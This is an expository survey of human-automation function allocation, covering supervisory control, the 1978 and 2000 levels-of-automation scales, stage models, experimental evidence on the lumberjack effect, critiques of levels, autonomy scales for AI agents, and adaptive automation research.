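
The group distinguished between sharing and trading control during a task. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, for example when the computer holds the vehicle steady while the operator positions the hand. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, for example when the operator tells the computer to start turning the valve.

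Sheridan, like Jordan, called people and machines complementary. Dividing work by predictability gives a designer more guidance than Jordan's principle did, but it can produce the leftover jobs that Licklider had warned about. The unpredictable tasks may not add up to a job that anyone can do well. For example, the supervisor may have to deal with a jammed valve after the computer has handled everything for an hour, and under Sheridan's principle there is only a "hope" that this will work.

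### From the seabed to the control room

Neville Moray, a psychologist who worked under the same Navy contract, examined this difficulty in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980). He wrote that there were good models of people as manual controllers but no general theory of supervisory control. In normal operation, the supervisor mainly searches through many readings for one that has gone outside its limits. When something fails, the supervisor must become an active controller again, using whatever understanding of the system they gained during normal operation. This role is close to the monitoring job that Fitts and his colleagues had advised against in 1951. Moray noted that very little research had studied supervisory control directly, so he extrapolated most of his advice from other studies.

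In February 1983 the National Research Council brought nine experts, including Sheridan and Moray, to Sarasota, Florida, for a two-day workshop. The research offices of the three armed services had asked for the committee that organised it. The experts discussed how to study supervisory control and how to make the results useful to designers. In their report, Sheridan and Hennessy applied the idea to aircraft, spacecraft, ships, chemical works, power stations, factory robots and military command centres. Supervisory control no longer had to involve a time delay. A power station operator may sit close to the plant but still works through computers that control the processes directly.

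The workshop report separates the computer that communicates with the supervisor from the computers below it, each of which controls a particular task. One supervisor can therefore direct many machines, though nobody can be aware of everything happening in all of them. The five jobs remain the same, but how they are divided varies between systems. In a nuclear power station, for example, an automatic system responds to the most extreme faults by inserting rods or injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions, and they manage the less threatening faults entirely themselves.

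Sheridan and Hennessy recommended giving well-defined tasks to the computer and ill-defined ones to the person, rather than automating whatever was possible, as control engineers usually did. This extended the undersea principle to all these systems. They acknowledged, however, that no existing model covered all the supervisor's functions together, and that a decade of modelling had produced little that a designer could readily apply.

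They also raised a problem that a designer cannot solve by classifying tasks. An operator may want to do a predictable job by hand to keep in practice, although the computer would do it more efficiently. The workshop advised the organisation running the system to adopt an explicit policy on such conflicts and keep to it when judging the operator's performance.

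## Levels and stages of automation

The 1978 undersea report by Sheridan and Verplank includes a table of ten levels of automation, ranked by how much of the deciding and acting the computer does when it shares a decision with a person. The table gives a designer ten options for each function, instead of the comparison rule's choice between a person and a machine.

The coastal radar station can illustrate all of them. An unidentified aircraft is approaching, and the station has to send one of several fighters to look at it. Sheridan and Verplank listed the person's part and the computer's part in separate columns, which would look roughly like this for the fighter:

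| Level | What the operator does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds out which fighters are available, chooses one and starts the order | Carries out the order |
| 2 | Chooses a fighter and starts the order | Lists the available fighters |
| 3 | Chooses a fighter, which need not be the suggested one, and starts the order | Lists the fighters and suggests one |
| 4 | Accepts or rejects the computer's choice and starts the order | Chooses a fighter |
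| 5 | Approves or refuses | Chooses a fighter and sends the order if the operator approves |
| 6 | Stops the order if it seems wrong | Chooses a fighter, announces the choice in plenty of time and sends the order unless stopped |
| 7 | Receives a report afterwards | Chooses, sends the order and always reports it |
| 8 | Can ask what happened | Chooses, sends the order and reports it only if asked |
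| 9 | Hears about it if the computer so decides | Chooses, sends the order and decides whether to report it |
| 10 | Hears about it if the computer so decides | Decides whether to send a fighter at all, and whether to report it |

Up to level 4, the operator must start the order. At level 2 the computer saves the operator some searching, and at level 3 it recommends an option while keeping the alternatives on the screen for comparison. At level 4 it presents only one fighter, which the operator can accept or reject. From level 5 upwards, the computer sends the order itself.

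If the operator does nothing, a fighter takes off at level 6 but not at level 5. At level 7 the computer sends the order before telling the operator, and levels 8 and 9 differ from level 7 only in the reporting. At level 10 the computer also judges whether the aircraft warrants sending a fighter.

### The one-column list

The best-known version of the scale is shorter. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed it as a single column of phrases about the computer. Several levels changed their meaning along the way:

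| Level | 1978 table | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, then turns the job over to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts |
| 3 | The computer lists the options and suggests one | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 6 | The computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action | The computer allows a restricted time for a veto |
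| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

Even at level 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table, the computer carried out the order, because they were describing ways to supervise a computer. The 2000 list starts with work done without a computer, so it covers a wider range.

The change at level 6 matters most. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to notice the announcement, check the fighter's fuel and press the stop button. If the computer waits 60 seconds before sending the order, the arrangement is level 6 in both versions. If the computer waits five seconds, the arrangement is still level 6 in the 2000 list, since five seconds is a restricted time. It does not meet the 1978 description, because the operator can't use the veto in time and learns about the order only after it has gone, as at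 level 7.

A designer who fills in the 1978 columns has to write down what the operator does and can then see whether the operator has time to do it. With the single column, the designer can choose "level 6" without considering the operator.

### What the ranks measure

The scale combines three quantities in what looks like a measurement of one. Levels 2 to 4 mostly concern who chooses, levels 5 and 6 concern who has authority to act, and levels 7 to 9 concern who informs whom. These can vary separately. For example, a computer at level 5 might send the fighter with the operator's approval and then never report whether it took off, but no level on the scale describes that combination.

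The steps between levels are also unequal. Suppose the operator is busy and misses one announcement in ten. Over 100 decisions at level 5, ten fighters that should have taken off stay on the ground. At level 6, ten take off without anyone checking the order. Moving from level 8 to level 9 doesn't change which fighters fly. The numbers are therefore ranks, like finishing places in a race, and arithmetic on them is meaningless. For example, a system with one function at level 2 and another at level 10 averages level 6, even though neither function gives the operator a veto.

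Even the order of the levels is doubtful in places. An operator at level 8 who never thinks to ask learns nothing, and may therefore know less than an operator at level 9 whose well-designed computer reports whatever is important.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues did not mean the list to stand alone. Their main proposal was to divide the work into four stages of automation, meaning four kinds of work that a designer can automate separately:

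1. **Acquiring information.** The radar sweeps the sky and filters out echoes from waves and birds.
2. **Analysing it.** Somebody joins the echoes into tracks and predicts where each aircraft is going.
3. **Deciding.** Somebody chooses a fighter.
4. **Acting.** Somebody sends the order.

Each stage can have any degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the ten-level list applies mainly to deciding. Rating each stage separately makes it easy to describe arrangements that a single number would obscure. In one condition of the flight task in *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), for instance, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release.

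The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, shows what such a profile looks like. Its crew can run it in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode:

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar searches and tracks by itself | The same |
| Analysing it | High: the computer classifies each track and ranks the threats, and the crew can overrule it | The same |
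| Deciding | Level 5: the computer proposes an engagement and the operator approves | Level 6, if the operator has time to stop it |
| Acting | High: the computer controls the launch and guides the missile | The same |

The two modes differ at only one stage. In both, the operator relies on the computer's analysis to know what is in the sky. If the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, an operator in semi-automatic mode still has to approve the launch, but may be looking at a screen that shows a missile. Requiring the operator's approval gives less protection than one might expect from a rating of 5 if the operator has no independent information.

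A designer provisionally chooses a level of automation for each stage, then applies two tests. Parasuraman and colleagues made human performance the primary test, which covers the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to trust the machine without checking, and loss of skill. The secondary test covers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The designer revises the levels and repeats the tests until the result is acceptable.

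Unlike the comparison rule, this model makes the person's likely performance depend on what the machine is doing.

Some invented figures show how the secondary test works. Suppose the computer picks an unsuitable fighter in 1 per cent of cases, and an operator who has to approve each order catches eight out of ten of these mistakes. Each approval takes 20 seconds. Over 1,000 orders:

- At level 5, two wrong orders go out, and the approvals cost 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, of delay.
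- At level 7, ten wrong orders go out and there is no delay.

Level 7 is better if a wrong order does less harm than 20,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500 seconds of delay, or about 42 minutes. That could well be true if the wrong order sends a fighter on a wasted trip. It is plainly false if the wrong order launches a missile that shoots down an airliner, though a 20-second wait may also be too long when the order is to launch a missile. Designers who use the model need to make this calculation, but the model supplies none of the figures. The same shortage of data had held back allocation methods since 1951.

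### A gun that fires unless somebody stops it

Many warships carry a gun for destroying missiles at the last moment. One such gun, the US Navy's Phalanx, has its own radar, and once the crew puts it in automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. An operator can order it to hold fire. This seems to be a clear case of level 6 on the 2000 list.

Suppose the radar picks up a missile 4.5 kilometres away and the gun has to open fire at 1.5 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the 3 kilometres in between in 10 seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to work out whether the target is really a missile, they can't veto in time and the gun is effectively at level 7. Against a missile at half that speed, the operator has 20 seconds, which is long enough to veto, and the same gun is at level 6. A designer therefore can't determine the level from the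 gun alone, because it also depends on the target.

The operator can also stop the gun partway through a burst, which none of the ten levels describes. More importantly, whether a person or the computer decides to fire depends on which decision is meant. The computer decides whether to fire at a particular missile, but a person chose to switch on the automatic mode, perhaps hours earlier and with as much time as the situation allowed, and so decided that the gun should fire that afternoon at anything that behaved like a missile.

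The four stages help to locate the problem, since every stage except deciding is clearly automatic, but they do not determine which decision to rate. People can probably contribute most to the second of the two decisions, because they know whether friendly aircraft are due and have time to think. A designer who concentrates on the veto may neglect the second decision.

### Experiments on more and less automation

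Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested their own scale of automation. Each level assigned four functions to the person, the computer or both, in different combinations: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels, during which the automation failed several times.

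People benefited most when the computer handled implementation, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been handling implementation themselves recovered less well. Having the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but raised performance only slightly. Performance was significantly lower when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

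These results support analysing automation by function rather than by level. The effect of adding automation depended on which function the computer took over, and an intermediate arrangement could be worse than either extreme. However, the experiment covered only one laboratory task.

A broader test came in 2014 from a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 existing experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised its purpose in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They expected a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine worked, but to make things worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. For example, surgeons with a highly automated navigation aid should operate faster and more accurately than surgeons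 with a simpler one, but have more trouble if the aid makes an error.

"Degree" here combines stages and levels. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates a later stage, or the same stage at a higher level. If one system has more automation at an early stage and the other has more at a late stage, there is no way to rank them. None of the 18 experiments compared two such systems.

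Because degrees are only ranks, the analysts used a statistic that needs nothing more, Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of conditions in an experiment, counts the pairs in which more automation went with a higher score, subtracts the pairs in which it went with a lower score, and divides by the number of pairs:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If two agree and one disagrees, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. (Ties need a small adjustment.) The analysts counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The averages were:

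| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern fits the lumberjack effect, though the result for awareness barely reached statistical significance and the result for workload narrowly missed it. Five studies found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

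The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts concluded that people recover much worse once the computer chooses for them. They found no safe middle level, and advised keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

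That advice is sensible, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks because it averages only the two experiments, out of six, that measured recovery after a breakdown. It also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's results, in which the damage came from taking people out of implementing, while their awareness improved when the computer did the selecting.

### Licensed operators in simulated power stations

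Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would carry over to experts. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four experiments in realistic power-station simulators.

In one study, from 2009, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After plant experts examined these 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected damage to performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it can show that heavy automation need not cause trouble,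 but not how its effects compare with those of lighter automation.

An experiment from 1998 raised a more basic problem. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by level of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from records of what the equipment did. They subtracted the number of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, did the same with durations, and then tried various combinations. The formulas disagreed with one another and with the experts, and almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible. A power station has interlocks, controllers, limits, protective systems and programmed sequences running at once, with no obvious way to add them up.

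The other two experiments, both from 2002, varied how far a computer carried out written operating procedures. In a French simulator, routine work was more efficient with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after failures. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures.

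*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the last experiment, which used licensed crews, as a test of the lumberjack effect. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance after failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for several reasons:

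- **The wrong thing failed.** The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The computerised procedures went on working throughout, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.
- **There was no routine measure.** The effect is a contrast between normal and failed conditions, and the experiment did not measure performance in normal ones.
- **The awareness measure was doubtful.** It asked operators how important various readings were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
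- **The sample was small.** With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment might have missed a real difference.

They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the prediction. In the 2018 analysis, operators reported significantly more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance measures. They defended the awareness measure, arguing that it had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked in another experiment.

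The objection about what failed seems to rule out treating the study as a refutation of the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't make the study evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues agreed that whether the effect applies to complex workplaces was still an open question. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for students doing fairly simple tasks, but too few experiments have tested trained crews when the automation itself breaks down.

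### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

Military planners had meanwhile turned the scale into a roadmap for unmanned vehicles, expecting each new vehicle to reach a higher level of autonomy. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, reported that the armed services were spending a good deal of time and money defining these levels. It recommended that the department abandon them.

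Its main objection was that a vehicle does many things at once, so it makes little sense to give the whole vehicle a single level, such as level 4. A drone may fly between waypoints by itself while a person searches its video for targets and a headquarters assigns aircraft to missions largely by hand. Each function has its own division of labour, which can change between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

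The Board also thought that levels directed attention to the computer rather than to what the person and computer could do together. Programmes that aimed for a particular level produced sophisticated functions with gaps between them, which the services had to fill with extra staff. Talk of rising levels also encouraged commanders to fear machines that nobody controlled. The Board replied that people supervise every such system to some degree, and that a machine is no more fully autonomous than a soldier.

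According to the Board, most of the roadmaps came from popular versions of Sheridan's early work. The Board described that work as done for NASA, although the 1978 table came from the Navy contract. In the Board's view, Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and others had mistaken it for a scale of machine intelligence.

In place of levels, the Board proposed looking at a design in three ways:

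1. **By rank of user.** The designer considers separately what the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander each need to do, and which parts of it a computer could take over.
2. **By phase of the mission.** The division of work can differ between preparation, the mission itself and the return.
3. **By trade-off.** The designer looks for what each piece of automation may make worse. A route planner that finds the best path for expected conditions, for example, may cope badly with unexpected ones.

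There were five such trade-offs, including one between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it no longer applies. The framework had some influence inside the Pentagon. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented it to industry as part of the background to the department's research plans.

The Board was right about roadmaps, but its argument is stronger against assigning one level to a whole vehicle than against using levels at all. A designer could follow all three of its steps and still write "level 5" beside a particular function in a particular phase, which is close to how the Board said Sheridan meant the scale. The framework also provides no method for deciding whether a person or a machine should perform each function. Designers who use it consider that question more often and in more detail, which is useful, but they still need the evidence about people and machines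 that was missing before.

### The debate of 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, with replies from other researchers. Kaber pointed out that individual experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results, and he thought that models of how people process information might not describe operators in complex systems. He wrote that the levels had little importance for design if they could not be connected to observed performance. But he wanted to keep the scales and add finer distinctions, because they were handy and human factors specialists had nothing better to give designers.

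Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered that a bad tool is not worth keeping just because there is no replacement. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had tested anyone other than students. Among those four, more automation was associated with better routine performance in one experiment, worse performance in another and no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured awareness found any effect on it.

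They also reported that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of the levels of cockpit automation but gave them up after some experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in many combinations, which cannot be ranked on a single scale, so the airlines let them choose whatever combination suited the situation. They also described a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, where a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on the scales asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

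Kaber could cite a success in the car industry, where the engineering society SAE had adopted six levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that SAE's scheme left out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also take over part of the driving. They took this as a sign that the levels were simple because their negotiators had set aside the difficult cases.

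The other replies defended the idea in different ways. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley stated her position in her title, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. Sheridan, who also commented, had remarked as early as 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

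These positions are closer than they sound. Nobody in the debate had shown that a designer could predict a trained crew's performance from the level of automation, and Kaber conceded this. The defenders' best argument is that a designer must decide whether a machine will act before or after a person approves, whatever that decision is called. This supports keeping a few clear distinctions, such as the one between levels 5 and 6, but gives little reason to keep the other eight levels.

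### New scales for AI agents

Since then, developers have begun building AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or writing software. Researchers have produced new scales for these agents, some ranking the program and others the person's role.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, published by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in February 2025, ranks programs by how much an AI model controls them. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argued that the risk to people rises with each level, and they opposed building programs at the highest one. Like the 2000 list, their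 scale describes only the machine's side, but its levels concern control of a program instead of a single decision.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang took the opposite approach later that year in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, naming their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and switch the agent off. This brings back the human column that disappeared between 1978 and 2000. Feng and his co-authors also treated the level as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent can still have a user who directs every step. The Defense Science Board had complained that the services confused the level with the ability.

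The 1978 table describes a single decision, but a user in the approver's role oversees an agent that takes many actions. The agent works by itself and asks for approval only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential. On the 1978 scale, it is at level 5 when it asks for approval and at level 7 or higher otherwise. Someone has to decide which actions are consequential, and if the agent decides, it also controls when the user has a say.

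## Allocation that changes during operation

After choosing a level of automation for every function, a designer still has to decide whether those levels should change during operation. In a static allocation, they stay the same. If the operator at the coastal radar station is responsible for identifying aircraft, that holds both on a quiet night and during a raid.

The objection is that such an allocation suits only the average moment. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this can matter. Treat the operator as a server who can identify μ aircraft an hour, and suppose that aircraft arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour. If identification times also vary at random, the average time from an aircraft's arrival to its identification is

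W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Suppose the operator can identify 60 aircraft an hour and 40 arrive. Then W is a twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes, which the designer may accept. But if 40 is the average of long quiet periods with 30 aircraft an hour and equally long busy ones with 50, W is 2 minutes in the quiet periods and 6 minutes in the busy ones, when the raid comes. The designer could give identification to the computer permanently, but the operator would then have very little to do on quiet nights.

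People also vary in ability. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a review for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) pointed out that automation designed for an average pilot wastes the ability of a better one, who could have kept more of the work.

### Who decides to shift

In dynamic allocation, tasks can shift between person and machine during operation. This is called adaptive automation if the machine decides when to shift, and adaptable automation if the person does. At the radar station, an adaptable system has a button the operator can press to hand identification to the computer. An adaptive system hands it over automatically when too many aircraft are waiting. In an intermediate arrangement, the computer can propose a shift and wait for approval, much as it can at level 5 of the ten-level scale.

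Researchers have not always distinguished these terms. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, calls automation adaptive if it can turn itself on or off "with or without the explicit consent" of the operator. Some papers in that volume distinguish "executive logic", in which the pilot has the final say, from "emergency logic", in which the computer acts alone.

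### A computer that helps when the queue grows

In the 1970s, William Rouse's group at the University of Illinois worked out the best-known rule for shifting tasks between person and computer, with a grant from NASA. Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, treated the pilot and the computer as two servers sharing a queue of tasks, and drew on earlier mathematical work on when to open and close a server. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, proposed that the computer act as a backup, taking work when the person has too much and giving it back when the load is acceptable again.

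The rule uses a weighted count of the events waiting for attention. If nₖ events are waiting in subsystem k, such as the fuel system, and cₖ is the relative cost of delay there, the count is

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … and so on for every subsystem

The computer switches on when N reaches an upper threshold M, and off when N falls to a lower threshold m.

This example applies the rule to a busy period at the radar station, when 50 aircraft appear each hour and the operator and computer can each identify 60 an hour. All aircraft count equally, including those the operator or computer is already identifying.

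| Rule for the computer | Average time to identify an aircraft | How often it switches on | Share of time it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 6.0 minutes | Never | 0% |
| On at three aircraft, off at two | 1.6 minutes | 11 times an hour | 16% |
| On at three aircraft, off at none | 1.4 minutes | 5 times an hour | 29% |
| Always on | 1.2 minutes | Stays on | 100% |

The computer removes most of the delay even though it works less than a fifth of the time. Separating the two thresholds halves the number of handovers, because the computer no longer stops and starts whenever the queue moves between two and three.

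The last row is a problem for the whole idea, because delay is shortest when the computer stays on. Chu and Rouse accepted this, writing that the best policy is to keep the computer on all the time if running and switching it carry almost no penalty. Their case for thresholds therefore depends on factors outside the queue. The person may do the work better but lack the time for all of it, and may become less alert with too little to do.

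Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, tested the rule on eight engineering students. Each flew a simulated Boeing 707 along a map while watching six dials. When a needle pointed down, the student called up a checklist and worked through it. Before the computer took over a dial, a symbol flashed for four seconds so the student could take the job first.

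The thresholds came from a simulation with a target of keeping the pilot busy about 70 per cent of the time. They ranged from 7, when events were rare and the autopilot was flying, to 1, when events were frequent and the pilot was flying by hand. The six subsystems could have at most six events waiting, so at a threshold of 7 the computer never helped.

The threshold in the experiment was usually 3. When events were frequent and the student flew manually, the computer's help cut the average time to deal with an event from 27.8 seconds to 19.2. When events were rare and the autopilot was reliable, the help made no difference. In runs where events were frequent and the autopilot could fail, the average was 19.0 seconds without help, 15.5 with a fixed threshold, and 13.3 with a threshold that dropped to 1 whenever the student had to fly by hand.

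The queueing model predicted most of these times fairly well without adjustment, though it predicted 32.9 seconds in a case where the measured time was 27.8. Chu and Rouse also found that the share of time a person was busy correlated highly with that person's ratings of effort, so a designer could use this share as a rough estimate of workload.

The test conditions favored the computer, which never made a mistake, so nobody had to check its work. Events were also unmistakable and arrived at steady average rates. Parasuraman and his co-authors doubted that such models would suit air combat, because an enemy will try to make events as unpredictable as possible. A threshold calculated for 50 aircraft an hour may be quite wrong for a raid designed to overwhelm the station.

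### The Navy and Air Force programmes

When Rouse first described adaptive aiding to pilots in 1974 and 1975, their comments ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By the late 1980s they were more positive, and the armed services were funding research on adaptive aiding.

The Naval Air Development Center in Warminster, Pennsylvania, commissioned the review by Parasuraman and colleagues from the Catholic University of America. John Deaton and Jeffrey Morrison of the Navy centre and Michael Barnes of an Army research unit were among its authors. They discussed four things that could trigger a shift:

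- An event can trigger it. In Aegis, the Navy's combat system for warships, the commander sets rules in advance. When an enemy aircraft comes within a certain range, for example, the computer can prepare a missile while the operator keeps the fire button. Such rules are easy to understand but ignore how busy the operator is.
- The computer can measure the pilot's workload or performance. This suits the individual, but the measure has to show which kind of work is excessive. A pilot with too much to look at may still cope well with spoken messages.
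- The computer can use physiological signals, such as brain activity or heart rate. It can record these continuously, even when the pilot isn't pressing anything, but a cockpit is a bad place to get a clean recording.
- A model of the pilot can predict trouble in advance, as the queueing model does. It is only as good as the theory behind it.

The Navy then ran the AFAIC programme to find out whether adaptive allocation helped. Jeff Grossman, at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, sponsored the programme, and the Warminster centre directed the work. NASA paid for part of the university research. By 1993 the programme had produced a series of experiments on desktop flight tasks and 13 provisional design guidelines, but no adaptive cockpit.

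The Pilot's Associate was more ambitious. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it and managed it jointly with the Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratories. *The Pilot's Associate* describes a network of expert systems, which are programs that apply knowledge collected from specialists. Two parts of the network assessed the situation and the state of the aircraft, two made plans, and another communicated with the pilot (Banks and Lizza, *Pilot's Associate*, 1991). For a first demonstration, engineers built four prototypes and ran them with a flight simulator (Pohlmann and Payne, *Pilot's Associate Demonstration One*, 1988).

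Rouse, Geddes and Hammer (1990) explain in *Computer-Aided Fighter Pilots* that the system adjusted its advice to a pilot's flying style without questioning the pilot during combat. To do that, a computer has to infer the pilot's intentions from the pilot's actions. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought it was not yet clear whether stored scripts could capture all of a fighter pilot's intentions. The Army followed with a helicopter version. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* lists its functions, including estimating the crew's intent, choosing what to display and allocating tasks.

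### Giving a task back for ten minutes

In the AFAIC experiments, people kept a marker on target, managed fuel, and watched engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. In one experiment, people who watched the gauges by hand caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions. When a computer watched the gauges and people had only to catch what it missed, they caught about 32 per cent. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70 per cent to 55 per cent.

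Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work would improve people's monitoring. A computer monitored the gauges for the first 40 minutes of the 90-minute experiment. One group then monitored them manually for ten minutes, regardless of performance. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many malfunctions did so, and nobody in a control group did. After that, the computer monitored the gauges for everyone.

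Morrison's volume gives figures for a test of this design on 18 non-pilots. All three groups initially caught about 35 per cent of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The two groups that could be given a manual spell averaged about 62 per cent afterwards. Their advantage shrank over the following blocks, but in a further experiment a second manual spell half an hour later kept performance up.

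This is decent evidence that occasional manual work makes people better monitors. It's weaker evidence for adaptive automation, because the group that took the gauges back on a schedule, regardless of performance, improved about as much as the group whose own performance triggered the change. Calculating a detection rate every ten minutes also required frequent malfunctions, and a pilot whose engine monitor fails once in several years may not get the same benefit.

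### Surprise, recovery and authority

The most obvious danger is that the operator won't notice a shift. The operator and computer may then do the same job, or each may leave it to the other. Designers can add warnings, such as Chu and Rouse's flashing symbol, but a busy person may miss those too. When the threshold dropped in their experiment, the students' ratings of effort did not change. Chu and Rouse thought the students were probably too occupied with the failed autopilot to notice the extra help. Missing it did no harm in this experiment, where the computer made no errors.

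Taking a task back from automation also takes time. Parasuraman and his co-authors quote an estimate from McDaniel's 1988 work on fighter cockpits. A pilot continuously watching an automated function can step in about a second after it fails. A pilot doing something else needs several seconds, because he must also work out what has happened, and the aircraft may not survive that long. He therefore has to keep watching the function, so automating it does not free his attention for other tasks.

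Laboratory evidence on switching tasks between people and automation is only partly reassuring. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) had 24 non-pilots work manually for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then manually again for ten, and repeated this over four sessions. Participants did the remaining tasks better while one was automated, though the gain was reliable only early on, and the return to manual work did no measurable harm. But these were planned handovers of a working system, so they do not show how fast someone recovers when the automation fails without warning.

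Shifting control too often also seems to hurt performance. In another AFAIC experiment, the computer took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time. In some sessions participants chose when this happened, and in others the computer did, after a warning. In what the researchers called a preliminary analysis, people performed worse the more often control shifted, and somewhat worse when the computer chose. To keep the number of shifts equal, the computer copied the timing chosen by a different participant, so its shifts reflected someone else's needs. People might have performed better with a computer that responded to their own.

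The Navy and Pilot's Associate researchers mostly wanted the pilot to keep authority. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommended an adaptive system with pilot input. They would let the computer act without consent only when waiting would be disastrous, but they recognised that giving consent adds to the pilot's work when the pilot is busiest.

People who control automation themselves may not turn it on when they need it. In a University of Minnesota experiment in Morrison's volume, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people switch on automation whenever they wanted. Early on, those managing fuel worst used it most, but later, when everyone was tired, those managing fuel worst rarely used it. Another paper in the volume suggests having the computer make the choice when workload is high and the person make it when workload is low. This would at least put the computer in charge when people are least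 likely to ask for help, but the researchers had not yet tested it.

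## Joint cognitive systems and the objection to substitution

Adaptive automation moves a task between person and machine on the assumption that the task stays the same. In the early 1980s several psychologists began to argue that it often doesn't. If a computer takes over tracking at the coastal radar station, the operator still identifies the aircraft but does so without having watched them move, which is a different job. This objection also applies to static allocations. Its most radical version is that designers should stop asking which functions belong to people and which to machines.

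### What automation leaves the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. These designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Licklider had noticed these leftover jobs in 1960, but Bainbridge explained in detail why people do them badly.

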